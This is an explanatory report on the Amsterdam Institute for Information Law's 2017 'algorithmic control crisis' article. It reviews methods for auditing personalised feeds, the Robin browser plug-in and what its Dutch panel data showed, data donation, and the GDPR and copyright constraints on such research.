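# The Institute for Information Law on the algorithmic control crisis and research into algorithmic agents

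## The algorithmic control crisis and the limits of auditing algorithms

An algorithmic agent is software that selects, ranks, recommends or creates content for a particular user. Examples include a Facebook news feed, a Google results page and the suggestions in an online shop. Because these agents adjust to each user, two people can open the same service at the same moment and see different things, and neither knows what the other saw. Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017), in *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, argued that society could therefore no longer see what its own media showed people, and that researchers would have to restore this visibility by observing what real users see. They built a browser plug-in, Robin, to try this.

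The Yale Journal of Law and Technology published the article in 2017. Yale's online repository gives 2018 on its cover sheet, and a copy appeared on the preprint server arXiv in October 2025, but both contain the 2017 text.

Five of the nine authors worked at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR): Bodo, Natali Helberger, Kristina Irion, Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius and Bram van Es. Bodo led the writing and came up with Robin's initial design. IViR has operated since 1986 and is the oldest research institute in the university's law faculty. Judith Möller, Nadine Bol and Claes de Vreese came from the Amsterdam School of Communication Research, and Bob van de Velde from the Information Language Processing Systems group. IViR and the communication school jointly ran the project behind the article, Personalised Communication, which studied how online services tailor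 news, politics, commerce and health information, what people do with the result, and whether legal intervention is needed. Although the article appeared in a law journal, the team was trying to build a measuring instrument, and much of the text reflects that aim.

### What the crisis consists of

Bodo and colleagues base their diagnosis of an algorithmic control crisis on three trends. Online communication had become centralised, with Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple each dominating several markets. These and smaller intermediaries were delegating more of their choices to algorithmic agents. As the agents personalised those choices, a growing share of what each person encountered online was unique to that person. Bodo and colleagues call this individual mix of information, which nobody else can see, an experience cocoon.

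A person inside a cocoon loses some of the old, easy ways to tell what everyone else is looking at, such as the evening news, the front page and the campaign poster. Society loses its overall picture of what people see. The owners, circulation, audiences and advertisers of newspapers and television were publicly known or easy to find out. Firms like Nielsen and GfK also ran regular, representative studies of what people watched and read, but nothing comparable existed for personalised feeds.

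Four gaps in knowledge make up the "crisis":

- Facts. Nobody has a systematic picture of what happens inside the cocoons or how they add up.
- Benchmarks. Even a good measurement of, say, the diversity of people's news diets would not tell anyone whether it was too low.
- Normative research, meaning work on what algorithmic control implies for the values a society wants to protect.
- Evidence on whether existing legal and policy tools work.

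The authors take on the missing facts and explicitly leave the rest alone.

The paper uses "control" to mean society's ability to observe what is going on and change course. It does not address how to keep a machine to its instructions, which readers who know the word from AI safety might expect. "Policy, regulation, and control hinge on our ability to monitor information," according to the paper.

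"Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis" argues that one person's experience of personalised media differs from another's "by an unknown degree". This claim about ignorance is hard to dispute, but it supports less than the word "crisis" suggests, because the difference might be small. The paper offers no measurement showing that people's experiences differ widely or that personalisation leaves them worse off. It does establish that nobody was in a position to check, which is reason enough to start measuring. It also predicted that personalised media would continue to lack the tools of bank supervision, such as stress tests and independent audits. Later EU law tested that prediction.

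### Five ways to study an algorithmic agent

Auditing is the standard way to study a black-box algorithm. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig and colleagues (2014) took the idea from field experiments on discrimination, in which researchers send employers matching résumés under the names "Emily" and "Lakisha" and count the replies. Bodo and colleagues drew on that paper for their own comparison of methods.

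One way to audit an algorithm is to read its source code to find out what it takes into account and how. Bodo and colleagues saw several problems with this approach. Companies rarely disclose their code, and full disclosure would help spammers. A more fundamental problem is that bias usually emerges when a system learns from data, so the code alone may not reveal it. Sandvig and colleagues gave the example of Reddit, whose ranking code was largely public, yet expert programmers still disagreed publicly about what it did.

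X, formerly Twitter, has published large parts of its recommender, about 615,000 lines of code, which allows a much better test of the limits of auditing. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the system backwards from the user's timeline and found 13 places where running code depends on something X left out. Some rules can be read directly in the code. The ranking pipeline drops any post older than 48 hours, and under the default settings a reply from someone the viewer does not follow keeps 0.5625 of its score (0.75 for being a reply, times 0.75 for coming from outside the viewer's network). But the models that predict whether a user will like or answer a post run elsewhere, and the 30 weights that turn those predictions into a ranking are all 0.0 in the release because X sets the real values outside the code. X has also added labels from its language model Grok, such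 as "spam" and "low quality", without releasing the prompts or definitions behind them.

So the 2017 objection holds up, except that code audits can reveal rules that engineers write by hand. Anyone who could read the 2023 versions of the same code could see that they multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark, which X sells by subscription, by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 the explicit boost no longer ran, and the checkmark had become one of many inputs to a model that outsiders cannot inspect. Engineers now write fewer such rules by hand than they used to. Bekavac and Mayer did not examine a rewritten version that X published separately in January 2026.

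In scraping, a script sends queries to a platform's public pages or its API (the interface a company offers to other people's software) and collects the answers. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this method on Netflix and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film. Bodo and colleagues objected that suitable APIs mostly did not exist or had severe limits. Even an API with few limits returns what a platform holds on the day of the query, which may differ from what users saw. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compares API data with what users saw on TikTok and Instagram around recent elections. The missing data include posts that authors or moderators had since removed.

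A sock-puppet audit replaces the user with a program. The researcher chooses the browsing history, location or type of browser, changes one of them, and records how the output changes. In *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube, the puppet is an automated Firefox browser with its language set to Kyrgyz, running on a machine physically in Kyrgyzstan. It opens the homepage, searches, watches videos and saves every recommendation. The researchers use each puppet only once so that one run cannot affect the next. Sock-puppet audits give researchers excellent control, but Bodo and colleagues doubted that the puppets resemble real users. Unless somebody compares the two, researchers can't tell whether an effect exists outside the experiment.

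In **crowdsourcing**, real people bring their own histories and profiles, and the researcher records what the agent serves them. Sandvig and colleagues used "crowdsourced audit" for paid testers who carry out set tasks, and "noninvasive user audit" for watching people's normal use, for which they suggested browser plug-ins. Bodo and colleagues use "crowdsourced" for the second approach, which includes Robin. They note that a large and varied sample is expensive, that conditions differ between people in ways nobody controls, and that the method raises legal and ethical problems.

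A researcher can also study how algorithms are developed, by sitting with a coding team or by writing an algorithm and reflecting on the choices involved. This can explain decisions, such as why an editor and an engineer chose one rule over another. But the context around a large system is too complicated for anyone to reconstruct fully, and knowing why a team built a feed does not reveal what the feed showed to anyone.

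### What a sock puppet misses

On an ordinary day, a person might get her news from several sources. In the morning she opens a newspaper's front page, which looks the same to every reader. At lunch her Facebook feed shows her a story about a minister, and she clicks through to a regional news site. In the evening she searches Google for the minister's name, reads two of the results and then watches the television news.

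An auditor of the search engine would create two artificial profiles, one with a browsing history like hers and one blank, search for the minister's name with each and compare the results. If the results differed, the auditor would learn that browsing history affects the ranking. The auditor still would not know that she had read the story at breakfast, that Facebook had made her curious, which results she skipped, or how much of her day's news came through a personalised channel.

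The effect of personalisation on what people know depends heavily on how much of their news comes through personalised sources. Bodo and colleagues thought this share was probably small for most people once television, radio and print were counted, but they also pointed out that search engines and social networks send many readers to news sites. A large effect found in an audit might therefore barely change what a reader knows about a minister, while a small effect on which news sites she is sent to might shape most of it. Auditing Google more carefully will not show which is the case.

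### The argument for watching users

The authors then turn to audits in general, which they say examine the supply side, meaning how a platform makes its recommendations. An auditor can judge the design in advance, by asking whether the code follows acceptable rules, or judge it by its results. The authors think both approaches fail, because code may stay unintelligible even when it is public, and judging by results "would require us to model all possible users and all possible circumstances".

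The point about code is mostly right, as X's release shows. The point about results would count against any empirical study, because none covers all possible users, and a panel of Dutch volunteers certainly would not. A sample is enough for most purposes, and researchers can then choose between sampling real people and simulating users.

The next argument is stronger. Users ignore recommendations, resist them and play with them, and their behaviour affects what they are shown next. The cocoon is thus a joint product of a person, several agents and much media that nobody personalised, so studying any single agent cannot reveal it. The platforms' own records would be the best evidence, but outsiders cannot have them. "Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis" therefore concludes that researchers must automatically record what a representative sample of people encounters online. If the question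 is what people saw, anyone who accepts the example of the minister should accept this conclusion too.

If the question is what the algorithm did, the argument does not go through, and the authors concede the reason when they admit how hard it is to control conditions among real users. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, put the difficulty in symbols. Let Y be an outcome, such as the share of political posts in a feed, S what the platform knows about a user, such as a declared age, and π the way the user behaves. The platform's response to age is

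E[Y | S = 55, π] − E[Y | S = 25, π],

with the same behaviour π in both terms. Comparing an actual 55-year-old with an actual 25-year-old gives

E[Y | S = 55, π₁] − E[Y | S = 25, π₀].

The two people click on different things, so the difference reflects both how the platform treats age and how it responds to their clicks. Adding more participants does not separate these effects, because older people would still click differently from younger people.

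Morosini and colleagues held π fixed by having a language model run 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting with the US election of November 2024. Each account followed one of 14 personas built from census data and a survey-based typology of political views. Accounts with the same persona differed only in the age, gender or location they showed to the platform. The algorithmic feed carried more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the chronological one. Changing the displayed age, gender or location made little difference on average, but it shifted the feed in different directions for different personas, an effect that a panel of real users could not have isolated. Because the personas were prompts, the experiment does not show what any actual voter read that month.

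Some designs offer some of the advantages of both panels and experiments with invented users. Morosini and colleagues cite studies that recruit real people and then alter what they see, through the browser or by switching conditions back and forth. Robin only recorded what people saw. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), on which accounts Twitter made visible before it became X, similarly offers a description of user experience "as opposed to a strict causal assessment". This limit matters for the institute's idea of control. A panel helps a society observe, but to correct something, a regulator also needs to know which part of the system to change, and experiments with invented users are more useful for that.

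### Where audit methods stand now

Researchers have mostly not followed the Amsterdam team's recommendation. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, a review since updated to cover papers published up to the end of 2024, found 176 audits of online platforms. The number grew from fewer than five a year before 2017 to more than 30 in both 2023 and 2024. Of the 176, 87 scraped a platform without modelling any particular user, a method that cannot detect an experience cocoon because it involves no user who could be in one. Another 48 simulated users with specific traits, 32 crowdsourced their data, and one examined the source code of some open-source news apps. Google Search was included in 67 of the studies and TikTok in five, while 132 studies examined English-language content and four examined Dutch.

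The quality of audits is in doubt, as well as their coverage. According to *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), itself an audit of TikTok, current audits are at an early stage, and their results may be hard to reproduce and may quickly go out of date. The factual gap of 2017 has narrowed for a few large platforms in English, but this literature has very little on what a Dutch reader sees in a day across all of them.

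### Surveillance as a research method

Part of the reason may be that researchers cannot study how companies monitor and profile users without also monitoring users, which Bodo and colleagues call "an almost unresolvable paradox." To follow someone from a front page to a feed to a search engine, researchers need more data than any one of those companies holds. Bodo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers like themselves "may be complicit" in the intrusion.

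Watching users to study algorithms involves a trade-off familiar from medical research. Participants consent, the researchers publish their findings, and nobody uses the data to sell advertising. But a record of someone's news reading and health queries is no less revealing for that, and a participant's feed includes many other people who never consented. The intrusion can also distort the evidence. Sandvig and colleagues warned in 2014 that watching users would work worst for matters like health and money, where people least want to be observed and where bad treatment by an algorithm might do the most harm.

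Bodo and colleagues suggest borrowing the principle of proportionality from public law, so that researchers choosing a method would consider whether a less invasive one is available. Applied to their own comparison, the principle would favor sock puppets for many questions, because using them doesn't invade anyone's privacy. Sock puppets can test, for example, whether a platform treats a declared age of 55 differently from 25. But they can't show what the woman with the newspaper learned about the minister, which researchers could find out only by observing her with her permission.

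## Robin, the browser plug-in, and what its data showed

Robin consisted of a plug-in that participants installed in their browser and a proxy server that relayed some of their web traffic. Bodo and colleagues compare the setup to a man-in-the-middle attack, in which an eavesdropper intercepts everything that passes between a browser and a website. Unlike the targets of such an attack, participants had agreed to it, and the team tried to delete the most private material before storing anything.

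### One page visit, step by step

Suppose the woman who reads about the minister has joined the study. At lunch she checks her bank balance and then opens Facebook.

1. The plug-in compares each address with the whitelist, the fixed list of sites on which Robin may record. Her bank is not on it, so the browser connects to the bank directly and Robin records nothing.
2. Facebook is on the list, so the plug-in sends her request through the proxy, which passes it on to Facebook.
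3. Facebook's reply arrives encrypted. The proxy decrypts it, copies it, encrypts it again and sends it to her browser.
4. Filters written specifically for Facebook remove passwords, private messages and other people's personal data from the copy.
5. The rest goes, encrypted, into a database. Researchers cannot open the database directly and have to query it through a software library on a secured server.

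In the 2017 article and another study from the project, the plug-in checks the list of sites before sending traffic to the proxy. According to *News Won't Find Me?* (Merten, Metoui and colleagues, 2022), a later study based on Robin's data, all of a participant's web traffic went to the proxy, which then discarded traffic from unlisted sites. This difference matters to participants because, in that version, their visits to unlisted sites also passed through the project's server.

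Robin could capture what a participant revealed about herself, knowingly or not, through cookies, trackers, her IP address and the technical fingerprint of her computer. It could also capture what she was shown, including news items, search results, advertisements and prices, and what she did next, such as liking, sharing or searching again. In principle the team could have collected mouse movements and even data from the camera and microphone. Bodo and colleagues write that the hard part was defining which data they did not want.

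Robin could not track people on phones, tablets or smart TVs. Bodo and colleagues call this their most important limitation. Mobile systems lacked browser plug-ins and kept apps strictly separate, which protects users from spying but also keeps researchers from collecting data. Even on a computer, Robin worked in only one browser, either Chrome or Firefox, so it could not track anyone who switched to another.

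### The whitelist and the filters

The published categories total 323 websites. News sites are the largest group, with 117, followed by 57 entertainment sites, 39 web shops and 32 health sites. The list also includes 16 search engines, 10 political party sites and 6 social media platforms. The rest are blogs and forums, price comparison sites, and reference and political discussion sites. For each site, a researcher had to fill in a form explaining why it was included and whether it contained private messages, financial details or information about people outside the study. One aim in the sample justification, which covered party websites, was to find out whether people visited these sites more often after moving to personalised news of one political leaning.

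The list limited the intrusion, but the team had to guess in advance where personalisation would matter. Adding a site later could mean asking every participant for consent again. Bodo and colleagues thought the restriction would hurt research on commerce more than research on politics, because advertisers and news media profile people differently.

The filters caused a more persistent problem because each one relied on the way a particular website packaged its data. If a filter deleted whatever a site put in a field called "recipient", and the site's engineers renamed the field "to", the filter would find nothing to delete. The name of the participant's correspondent would then be stored, with no error message to alert anyone. Any of the several hundred sites could change at any time, so somebody had to keep checking and rewriting filters, and Bodo and colleagues admit that they could not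 guarantee the removal of everything unwanted. CentERdata, the organisation that manages the survey panel, insisted on a further layer of filters to remove home and email addresses, which the team could legally have collected.

### From 1,600 planned participants to 97

The team planned to collect data for 24 months from 1,600 people recruited from the LISS panel, a Dutch survey panel of about 7,000 people drawn at random from the population register. Half of those asked in a preliminary study consented, and slightly fewer did in the live recruitment.

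In *Vulnerability in a tracked society*, Bol, Strycharz and colleagues (2020) report that 712 panel members, 45% of the target, agreed to take part between February and June 2017. Merten and colleagues write that 712 were "contacted". The first version is more likely, because with a consent rate below 50%, contacting 712 people would have produced fewer than 356 participants, and Merten and colleagues count 413 who used the plug-in.

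| People | What the number counts |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | Planned participants |
| 712 | Panel members who agreed to take part |
| 413 | Those who used the plug-in and answered a survey, June 2017 to June 2018 |
| 115 | Those among the 413 with usable data on news in their Facebook feed |
| 97 | Those with Facebook data in January and February 2018 |
| 80 | Those among the 97 who also completed the survey of November 2017 |

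In describing their method, Bol and colleagues explain that the 615 participants lost in the drop from 712 to 97 included both people who had removed or switched off the plug-in and people who did not visit Facebook in that browser during those two months. Their discussion mentions only the first group, saying that the remaining participants "stopped using the plugin". Data from Merten and colleagues suggest that the second group may have been large. Of their 413 plug-in users, 178 dropped out of the Facebook analysis because they used Facebook little or not at all on the tracked device in a whole year, even though the team had set them a task on Facebook. Many presumably used it on their phones. So Robin lost much of its Facebook data because it could not track mobile devices, and not only because participants had second thoughts.

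The 80 people with both Facebook data and survey answers were younger than the 487 who only answered the survey (42 on average, against 49), more often women (65% against 49%) and more confident about their online skills. The two groups hardly differed in education, income or trust in online companies. Bodo and colleagues had worried that a clear explanation of the project would put off the most privacy-conscious people. The similar levels of trust don't show whether this happened, because the comparison leaves out everyone who refused at the start.

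### Who saw which posts on Facebook

Bol and colleagues wanted to know whether companies aim particular content at vulnerable people. From 5,611 Facebook items they selected 2,814 "branded" posts, meaning public news feed posts from the page of a company or other organisation. They sorted the senders into 20 industries. Entertainment accounted for a quarter of the posts and beauty and fashion for 13%.

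For each industry they then ran a logistic regression, a model that estimates how a person's characteristics relate to the odds of seeing at least one such post. An odds ratio of 1 means no relation, 2 means doubled odds and 0.5 means halved odds. After gaps in the survey data, 77 people were left in the models. Eight relations came out as statistically significant:

| Posts about | Characteristic | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
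|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Being male | 9.55 | 1.99 to 45.86 |
| Electronics | Being male | 7.73 | 1.72 to 34.75 |
| Health | Being male | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.51 |
| Health | Each year of age | 1.08 | 1.02 to 1.15 |
| Health | Each point of trust in online companies | 2.17 | 1.00 to 4.70 |
| Political parties | Each year of age | 1.34 | 1.01 to 1.79 |
| Beauty and fashion | Each year of age | 0.95 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
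| Entertainment | Each step in education | 0.46 | 0.24 to 0.89 |

The intervals are very wide. For men and car posts, the data are about as consistent with a doubling of the odds as with a 45-fold increase. The result for political parties is based on only 25 posts in the entire data set. An odds ratio of 1.34 per year of age would mean that ten extra years multiply the odds almost twentyfold, which is hard to believe.

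A bigger problem, which Bol and colleagues do not discuss, is that the study found about as many significant results as chance alone would produce. The supplement to *Vulnerability in a Tracked Society* shows that each of the 20 models had the same eight predictors: age, gender, education, income, online confidence, trust, and two measures of knowledge about online marketing. That makes 160 coefficients. If none of the characteristics had any effect, about eight coefficients would still be significant at the 5% level, and the study found eight. Two of them, the links between men and cars and between men and electronics, are also significant at the 1% level, where chance would produce between one and two.

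The eight results are no more than chance alone could be expected to produce, and the data don't show which of them, if any, are real. Some may be, as it is plausible that men see more car posts. Bol and colleagues warn that with so few people they may have missed real effects. Running many tests on a small sample also carries the opposite risk, of reporting effects that do not exist.

The study's conclusions go well beyond this evidence. It states that health industries "are clearly targeting specific users". A further test found that people in poorer health were more likely to see health posts (an odds ratio of 0.31 for each point of better self-rated health, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.94), but age is no longer significantly related to health posts in that model. The discussion also describes women as seeing fashion and beauty content, though the model for beauty shows no significant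 relation with gender.

The researchers also could not tell whether a company had paid to place a post, whether the participant followed the company's page, or whether a friend had shared it. Their printed examples include a "health" post that is a popular science item about an animal that can regrow its brain, and a "political party" post that appeals for the DREAM Act, an American immigration bill that no one would pay to promote to Dutch voters. A woman who sees more health posts than her husband may follow more health pages. As with the 55-year-old and the 25-year-old, Robin's data cannot separate her behaviour from the platform's choices. Bol and colleagues measured exposure and interpreted it as "targeting".

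### How people reached the news

Robin was better suited to the question that had motivated it, which was how people move between personalised and ordinary sources during the day. Möller, van de Velde and colleagues tracked 302 Dutch internet users between January 2017 and February 2018. They describe the study in *News website, search engine or social media?*, a 2019 summary of their journal article *Explaining Online News Engagement Based on Browsing Behavior* (2020). They refer only to "a browser plugin", but it was Robin. Merten and colleagues credit Bodo, van de Velde and others from the 2017 team with building the tool they used, and cite the journal article for a description of it.

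Möller and colleagues grouped participants by how they usually arrived at a news story. About 33% mainly went to a news outlet's website, 32% mainly came through a search engine, and 25% combined the two with a little social media. Only 11% relied mainly on social media, although half of all participants had reached news that way at least once.

According to the popular "filter bubble" argument, newsfeed algorithms detect extreme views and cater to them, so people with such views should prefer to get their news from social media. Möller and colleagues found no link between political extremism and any preferred route to the news. This counts against a simple version of the argument, though a sample of 302 could easily miss a modest link. Knowing how people reach the news also doesn't show what they read, since two people who both rely on Facebook could still read entirely different things.

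Interest in politics did matter. People with more of it were more likely to prefer social media to news sites, while people who trusted the media tended to go to news sites directly. Merten and colleagues found that political interest also mattered within the Facebook feed. News made up about 4% of the items there on average, but about 10% for participants with the highest political interest and less than 3% for those with the lowest. Education and income made no significant difference. These figures give little support to the hope that social media would bring news to people who never look for it.

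Merten and colleagues also suggest that political interest may matter more for reading news through social media than through news websites, because it was a significant predictor only for social media. But the two estimates are nearly the same, at 0.07 for social media and 0.06 for news websites, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04, so the difference in significance is weak evidence that political interest matters more for one than the other. A simpler comparison in the same study is more informative. After reading a story on a news site, people went on to more news 41% of the time, compared with 22% after a story they had reached through social media.

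In *Online news consumption*, Vermeer (2021) analysed the order in which people clicked. Her data, from the same tool, cover more than a million pages on 175 websites over eight months. She modelled them as a Markov chain, which estimates how likely each type of page is to follow the one a person is on. People often went straight to their favourite outlet, usually a mainstream one, and stayed there. They also strongly preferred entertainment news to any other topic.

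That is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Möller and colleagues that most news use is incidental, a by-product of searching or scrolling. Part of their evidence is that 81% of people had come across news through search at least once in a year, which is a low threshold. Vermeer's sequences are a better guide to how much news reaches people through personalised channels, and they support the 2017 guess by Bodo and colleagues that the share was small, at least on computers. The results could be quite different on phones, where people may scroll more and type fewer addresses.

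### A permanent panel

Bodo and colleagues regarded Robin as a stopgap. Ideally, they wanted a permanent, representative national panel, modelled on Nielsen's measurement of television audiences and run or overseen by independent third parties. Its members would allow "full insight" into their online behaviour. Researchers would no longer have to build a tool and recruit participants for each project, and society would have a continuous record to consult.

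Such a panel would be harder to run than a television panel. A television meter only has to record which channel is on, because everyone watching that channel sees the same programme. Knowing which service someone uses reveals almost nothing about what a personalised feed shows them, so the panel would have to copy the content itself, on every device, without a whitelist. Its members would give up far more privacy than Robin's participants did, and fewer than half of the people asked agreed even to take part in Robin. A permanent organisation could pay people better and maintain its filters, but it could not make reluctant people join, and without them the panel would not be truly representative.

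Later academic trackers have addressed some of Robin's gaps. In *How affect shapes online information seeking about political actors*, Puschmann and colleagues (2025) combined surveys with the tracked searches of 1,863 Germans, more than four times the 413 people in Robin's largest published sample. They tracked searches on computers and also on phones, which Robin could not reach. Haim, Breuer and Stier combined a survey with tracked browsing and separately tracked Facebook data to study people who expect the news to find them.

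### Data donation

Data donation studies collect data without monitoring participants' browsing. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, anyone can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the company normally has a month to reply. Participants make this request and pass the copy to researchers.

Suppose researchers want to know which videos the woman watched on TikTok during an election campaign. She requests her data in the app's settings, choosing a format that software can read. When the file is ready, often within days, she downloads it and opens it in a program the researchers have supplied. The program runs on her own computer and extracts only the viewing history for the relevant weeks. She checks the list, deletes anything she wants to keep private, and sends the rest to the researchers, who link it to her survey answers.

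She sees exactly what she is handing over, which no participant in Robin could do in real time. The file can also cover months before she heard of the study, when being observed could not have changed her behavior, and it includes what she did on her phone. But each file covers only one company, so following her from a front page to a feed to a search engine takes several requests and a lot of patience. The company also decides what goes into the file, and a list of the posts she liked is of little use to someone who wants to know what she scrolled past.

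In *Fulfilling Data Access Obligations*, Hase, Ausloos and colleagues (2024) collected the experiences of researchers who had run such studies and compared them with what the law requires. Platforms often failed to explain when and how people could get their data, supplied files without saying what the entries measured, and left out information they held. The researchers concluded that most of the difficulties came from platforms not complying with the law. The omissions are the worst of these faults for research on experience cocoons, because a researcher who finds no political videos in a file can't tell whether the user saw none or the platform didn't list them.

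The right of access may also become narrower. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that people do not have to give a reason for requesting their data. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that companies could refuse a request, or charge for it, when someone abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Read literally, that includes donating data to a university. It is less clear whether a donation would count as abuse, but a platform that did not want to be studied could argue that it does. The participant would then have to decide whether to contest the refusal, with little to gain from a dispute.

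## Legal and ethical obstacles to independent research

Before Robin could record anything, the Amsterdam team had to comply with data protection law and satisfy ethics reviewers and the survey panel's managers. Website owners also had rights that might block the research. Bodo and colleagues worked through the data protection rules in detail but left the owners' rights largely outside the scope of their article. The law has since changed mostly in researchers' favour, although less has changed for tools like Robin than for other kinds of research.

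### Browsing records as sensitive data

EU data protection law applies to any information about a person whom someone could identify, directly or indirectly. Suppose Robin's database lists the woman who reads about the minister as participant 412, and a separate file links that number to her name. Her data are pseudonymised, but the law still covers them because anyone with both files can identify her. Even without the second file, her searches for her street, employer and children's school might identify her. Data become anonymous only when nobody can trace them back to a person with reasonable effort. The team could therefore publish regression tables freely, but not the browsing records behind them.

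In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for every recipient. Data protection rules may therefore not apply to an outside researcher who receives coded records and has no realistic way to identify anyone. The rules still apply to a team that holds the key linking the codes to people, and browsing histories are often so detailed that a recipient could identify people without the key.

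Some of Robin's data also fell under stricter rules, because visits to a party's website suggest political opinions and searches for a disease suggest something about health. EU law bans processing these "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. The 1995 directive in force in 2017 had no explicit exception for research, so the team relied on each participant's explicit consent. It needed consent for the plug-in anyway, because the e-Privacy Directive requires it before anyone stores or reads information on a user's device.

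The GDPR replaced the 1995 directive in May 2018. Article 9(2)(j) allows researchers to use sensitive data where their work requires it, provided that EU or national law sets suitable safeguards. Under the Dutch rules, the research must serve the public interest, and asking for explicit consent must be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Dutch law had a similar exception before 2018.

Robin's team recruited people individually through a panel, so it could easily ask each of them for consent. A new Robin would still need its participants' consent, which the e-Privacy rule also requires. The research ground might help more with other people who appear in a participant's feed, such as a friend who posts about an illness, since researchers have no practical way to ask them all.

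### What to collect, why, and for how long

Under the principle of data minimisation, researchers may collect only the personal data their purpose requires. This is awkward for exploratory work. The team used the whitelist and the filters to comply. The GDPR keeps the principle for researchers and adds that they should use data that no longer identify anyone whenever such data are enough.

Storage limitation means deleting identifiable data once they are no longer needed for their purpose. Researchers have good reasons to keep data forever, because they may think of new questions or have to answer doubts about old results. The team decided to delete the unprocessed personal data five years after the last publication, so each new paper postpones the deletion. If the 2022 study by Merten and colleagues is the last, the team can keep the data until 2027. This arrangement would be easier to defend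 today, because the GDPR lets researchers keep personal data for longer than others may, as long as they use them only for research and protect them properly.

Purpose limitation was harder to reconcile with a project that ran for years and covered four fields. Under this rule, researchers must state their purpose before they collect data and may not use the data for anything incompatible with that purpose. The team described its purpose as "research into the effects of personalized communication", which is broad enough to cover car advertisements and election news.

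The GDPR is more flexible here. It treats the reuse of lawfully collected data for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, if suitable safeguards are in place. Under recital 33, people should also be able to consent to "certain areas of scientific research", because researchers often cannot specify every purpose in advance. But recitals only guide the interpretation of a law, and the EU's data protection authorities, in their joint guidelines on consent, read this one more strictly for sensitive data, which Robin collected. The team's description might still be specific enough because it names a field of research, though a request to use someone's data for "science" probably would not be.

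### Consent and the people who refuse

Valid consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and researchers cannot obtain it through fine print or infer it from silence. Robin's participants had to understand a proxy server, a whitelist, a set of filters and their own legal rights. CentERdata found the first consent form too long and complicated. The team rewrote it with a designer and experimented with video, which took more research time than anyone had planned.

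Bodo and colleagues feared losing privacy-conscious participants. These people may also be the ones who block trackers and delete cookies, which leaves platforms with less information for personalising what they see. If so, a panel without them will overstate how much personalisation the public encounters, and recruiting more of the people who are willing to join will not correct this.

Members of the LISS panel answer surveys regularly, so CentERdata already knew a good deal about the people who refused to take part. Comparing their earlier answers with those of the people who joined could have shown how the two groups differed. Researchers could then have given more weight to participants who resembled the refusers, though this would have worked only if some privacy-conscious people had joined.

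Consent also affects behaviour. Participants should know when someone is observing them, but researchers want them to forget it and browse as usual. The team put participants' right to know first and accepted the possible loss of realism.

### Ethics boards and open data

The project had to pass ethics reviews by both the university and the EU body that funds research. The boards applied much the same principles but were used to different kinds of research. Legal scholars rarely collect data about people, so a tracking study may seem intrusive to them but routine to a social science or medical board.

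The rules on sharing data conflicted more sharply. The Dutch universities' code of conduct required researchers to keep raw data for at least five years and make them available to other scientists on request, with little time or effort. The communication school's ethics guidelines barred researchers from passing on data that could lead back to a participant, and data protection law also weighed against sharing such data. Researchers with a database of browsing histories could not fully comply with all of these rules.

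Bodo and colleagues suggested that peer reviewers who needed to check a result should apply to an ethics committee, which would release only the data needed for the check. This would let reviewers catch errors but would do little for scientists who wanted to use the data for new work.

Companies that supply data can cause the same problem. In *Information Law and the Digital Transformation of the University* (2023), Ausloos, Meiring and colleagues quote a researcher who abandoned a project because the data provider would not let reviewers see the data. The university's executive board commissioned the study from IViR.

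### The team's internal safeguards

Critics of consent, including some of the 2017 team in their other work, point out that people often cannot foresee what will happen to their data, no matter how clear the consent form is. The team therefore added controls that did not depend on participants' vigilance.

Researchers had to write a justification for each whitelisted website, including how the team would protect any private material. The draft form has spaces for approval by the project's principal investigators and by CentERdata. Participants could read the justifications online.

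A privacy and ethics working group of project members managed the consent records, answered complaints and handled outsiders' requests for data. A privacy steering committee oversaw the group, with equal numbers from the university and CentERdata and one external member. The committee could veto the wording of the consent form, the technical design, the categories of websites and the data management plans.

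The veto gave power to people who would not write papers from the data. CentERdata had its own reason to be careful, because an angry panel member might leave and be lost to every other study that used the panel. That made it a useful check on the researchers, although its interest in keeping panel members was not quite the same as an interest in protecting them. Bodo and colleagues describe how the committee was supposed to work but report no case in which it used its veto.

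### Copyright, databases and terms of use

Robin copied pages from hundreds of sites, and copyright protects much of what appears on them. The EU also has a database right, which protects substantial investment in collecting data and can allow a website owner to forbid copying. Bodo and colleagues noted that whether this right applies depends on the site. Twitter's terms of use were more permissive towards research than Facebook's, and it was unclear whether such terms bound researchers at all.

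The paper mentioned a proposed copyright exception for research, which became law in the 2019 Copyright Directive. Article 3 lets research organisations copy protected material and extract data from databases for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis to find patterns, trends and correlations. Under Article 7, contract terms that contradict this exception are unenforceable. If a university subscribes to a newspaper whose terms forbid automated copying, its researchers can still copy the articles to analyse them.

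This provides much of what the 2017 authors had hoped for, but Article 3 applies only to material that researchers can already access lawfully. Ausloos and colleagues stress that it gives them no new access. Article 3 also fits Robin imperfectly. The woman's Facebook feed exists only in her account, and although she has lawful access to it, the directive does not make clear whether the university has access through her. Article 7 probably also leaves in place rules about how people get access, such as a ban on fake accounts, which could still obstruct a sock-puppet audit.

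In a 2015 case about Ryanair's flight data, the Court of Justice held that the limits EU database law places on contracts do not apply to a database protected by neither copyright nor the database right. The owner of such a database can therefore use terms and conditions to impose restrictions that those limits would otherwise prevent.

In practice, terms of use deter researchers. One member of a faculty ethics board told Ausloos and colleagues that the board would reject a project if the website's terms prohibited scraping. This policy is stricter than copyright law requires for text and data mining of material that the university can lawfully access. Another researcher remarked that "everyone scrapes social media". A university team that built a database of Dutch tweets read Twitter's terms so cautiously that its tool would not display the tweets.

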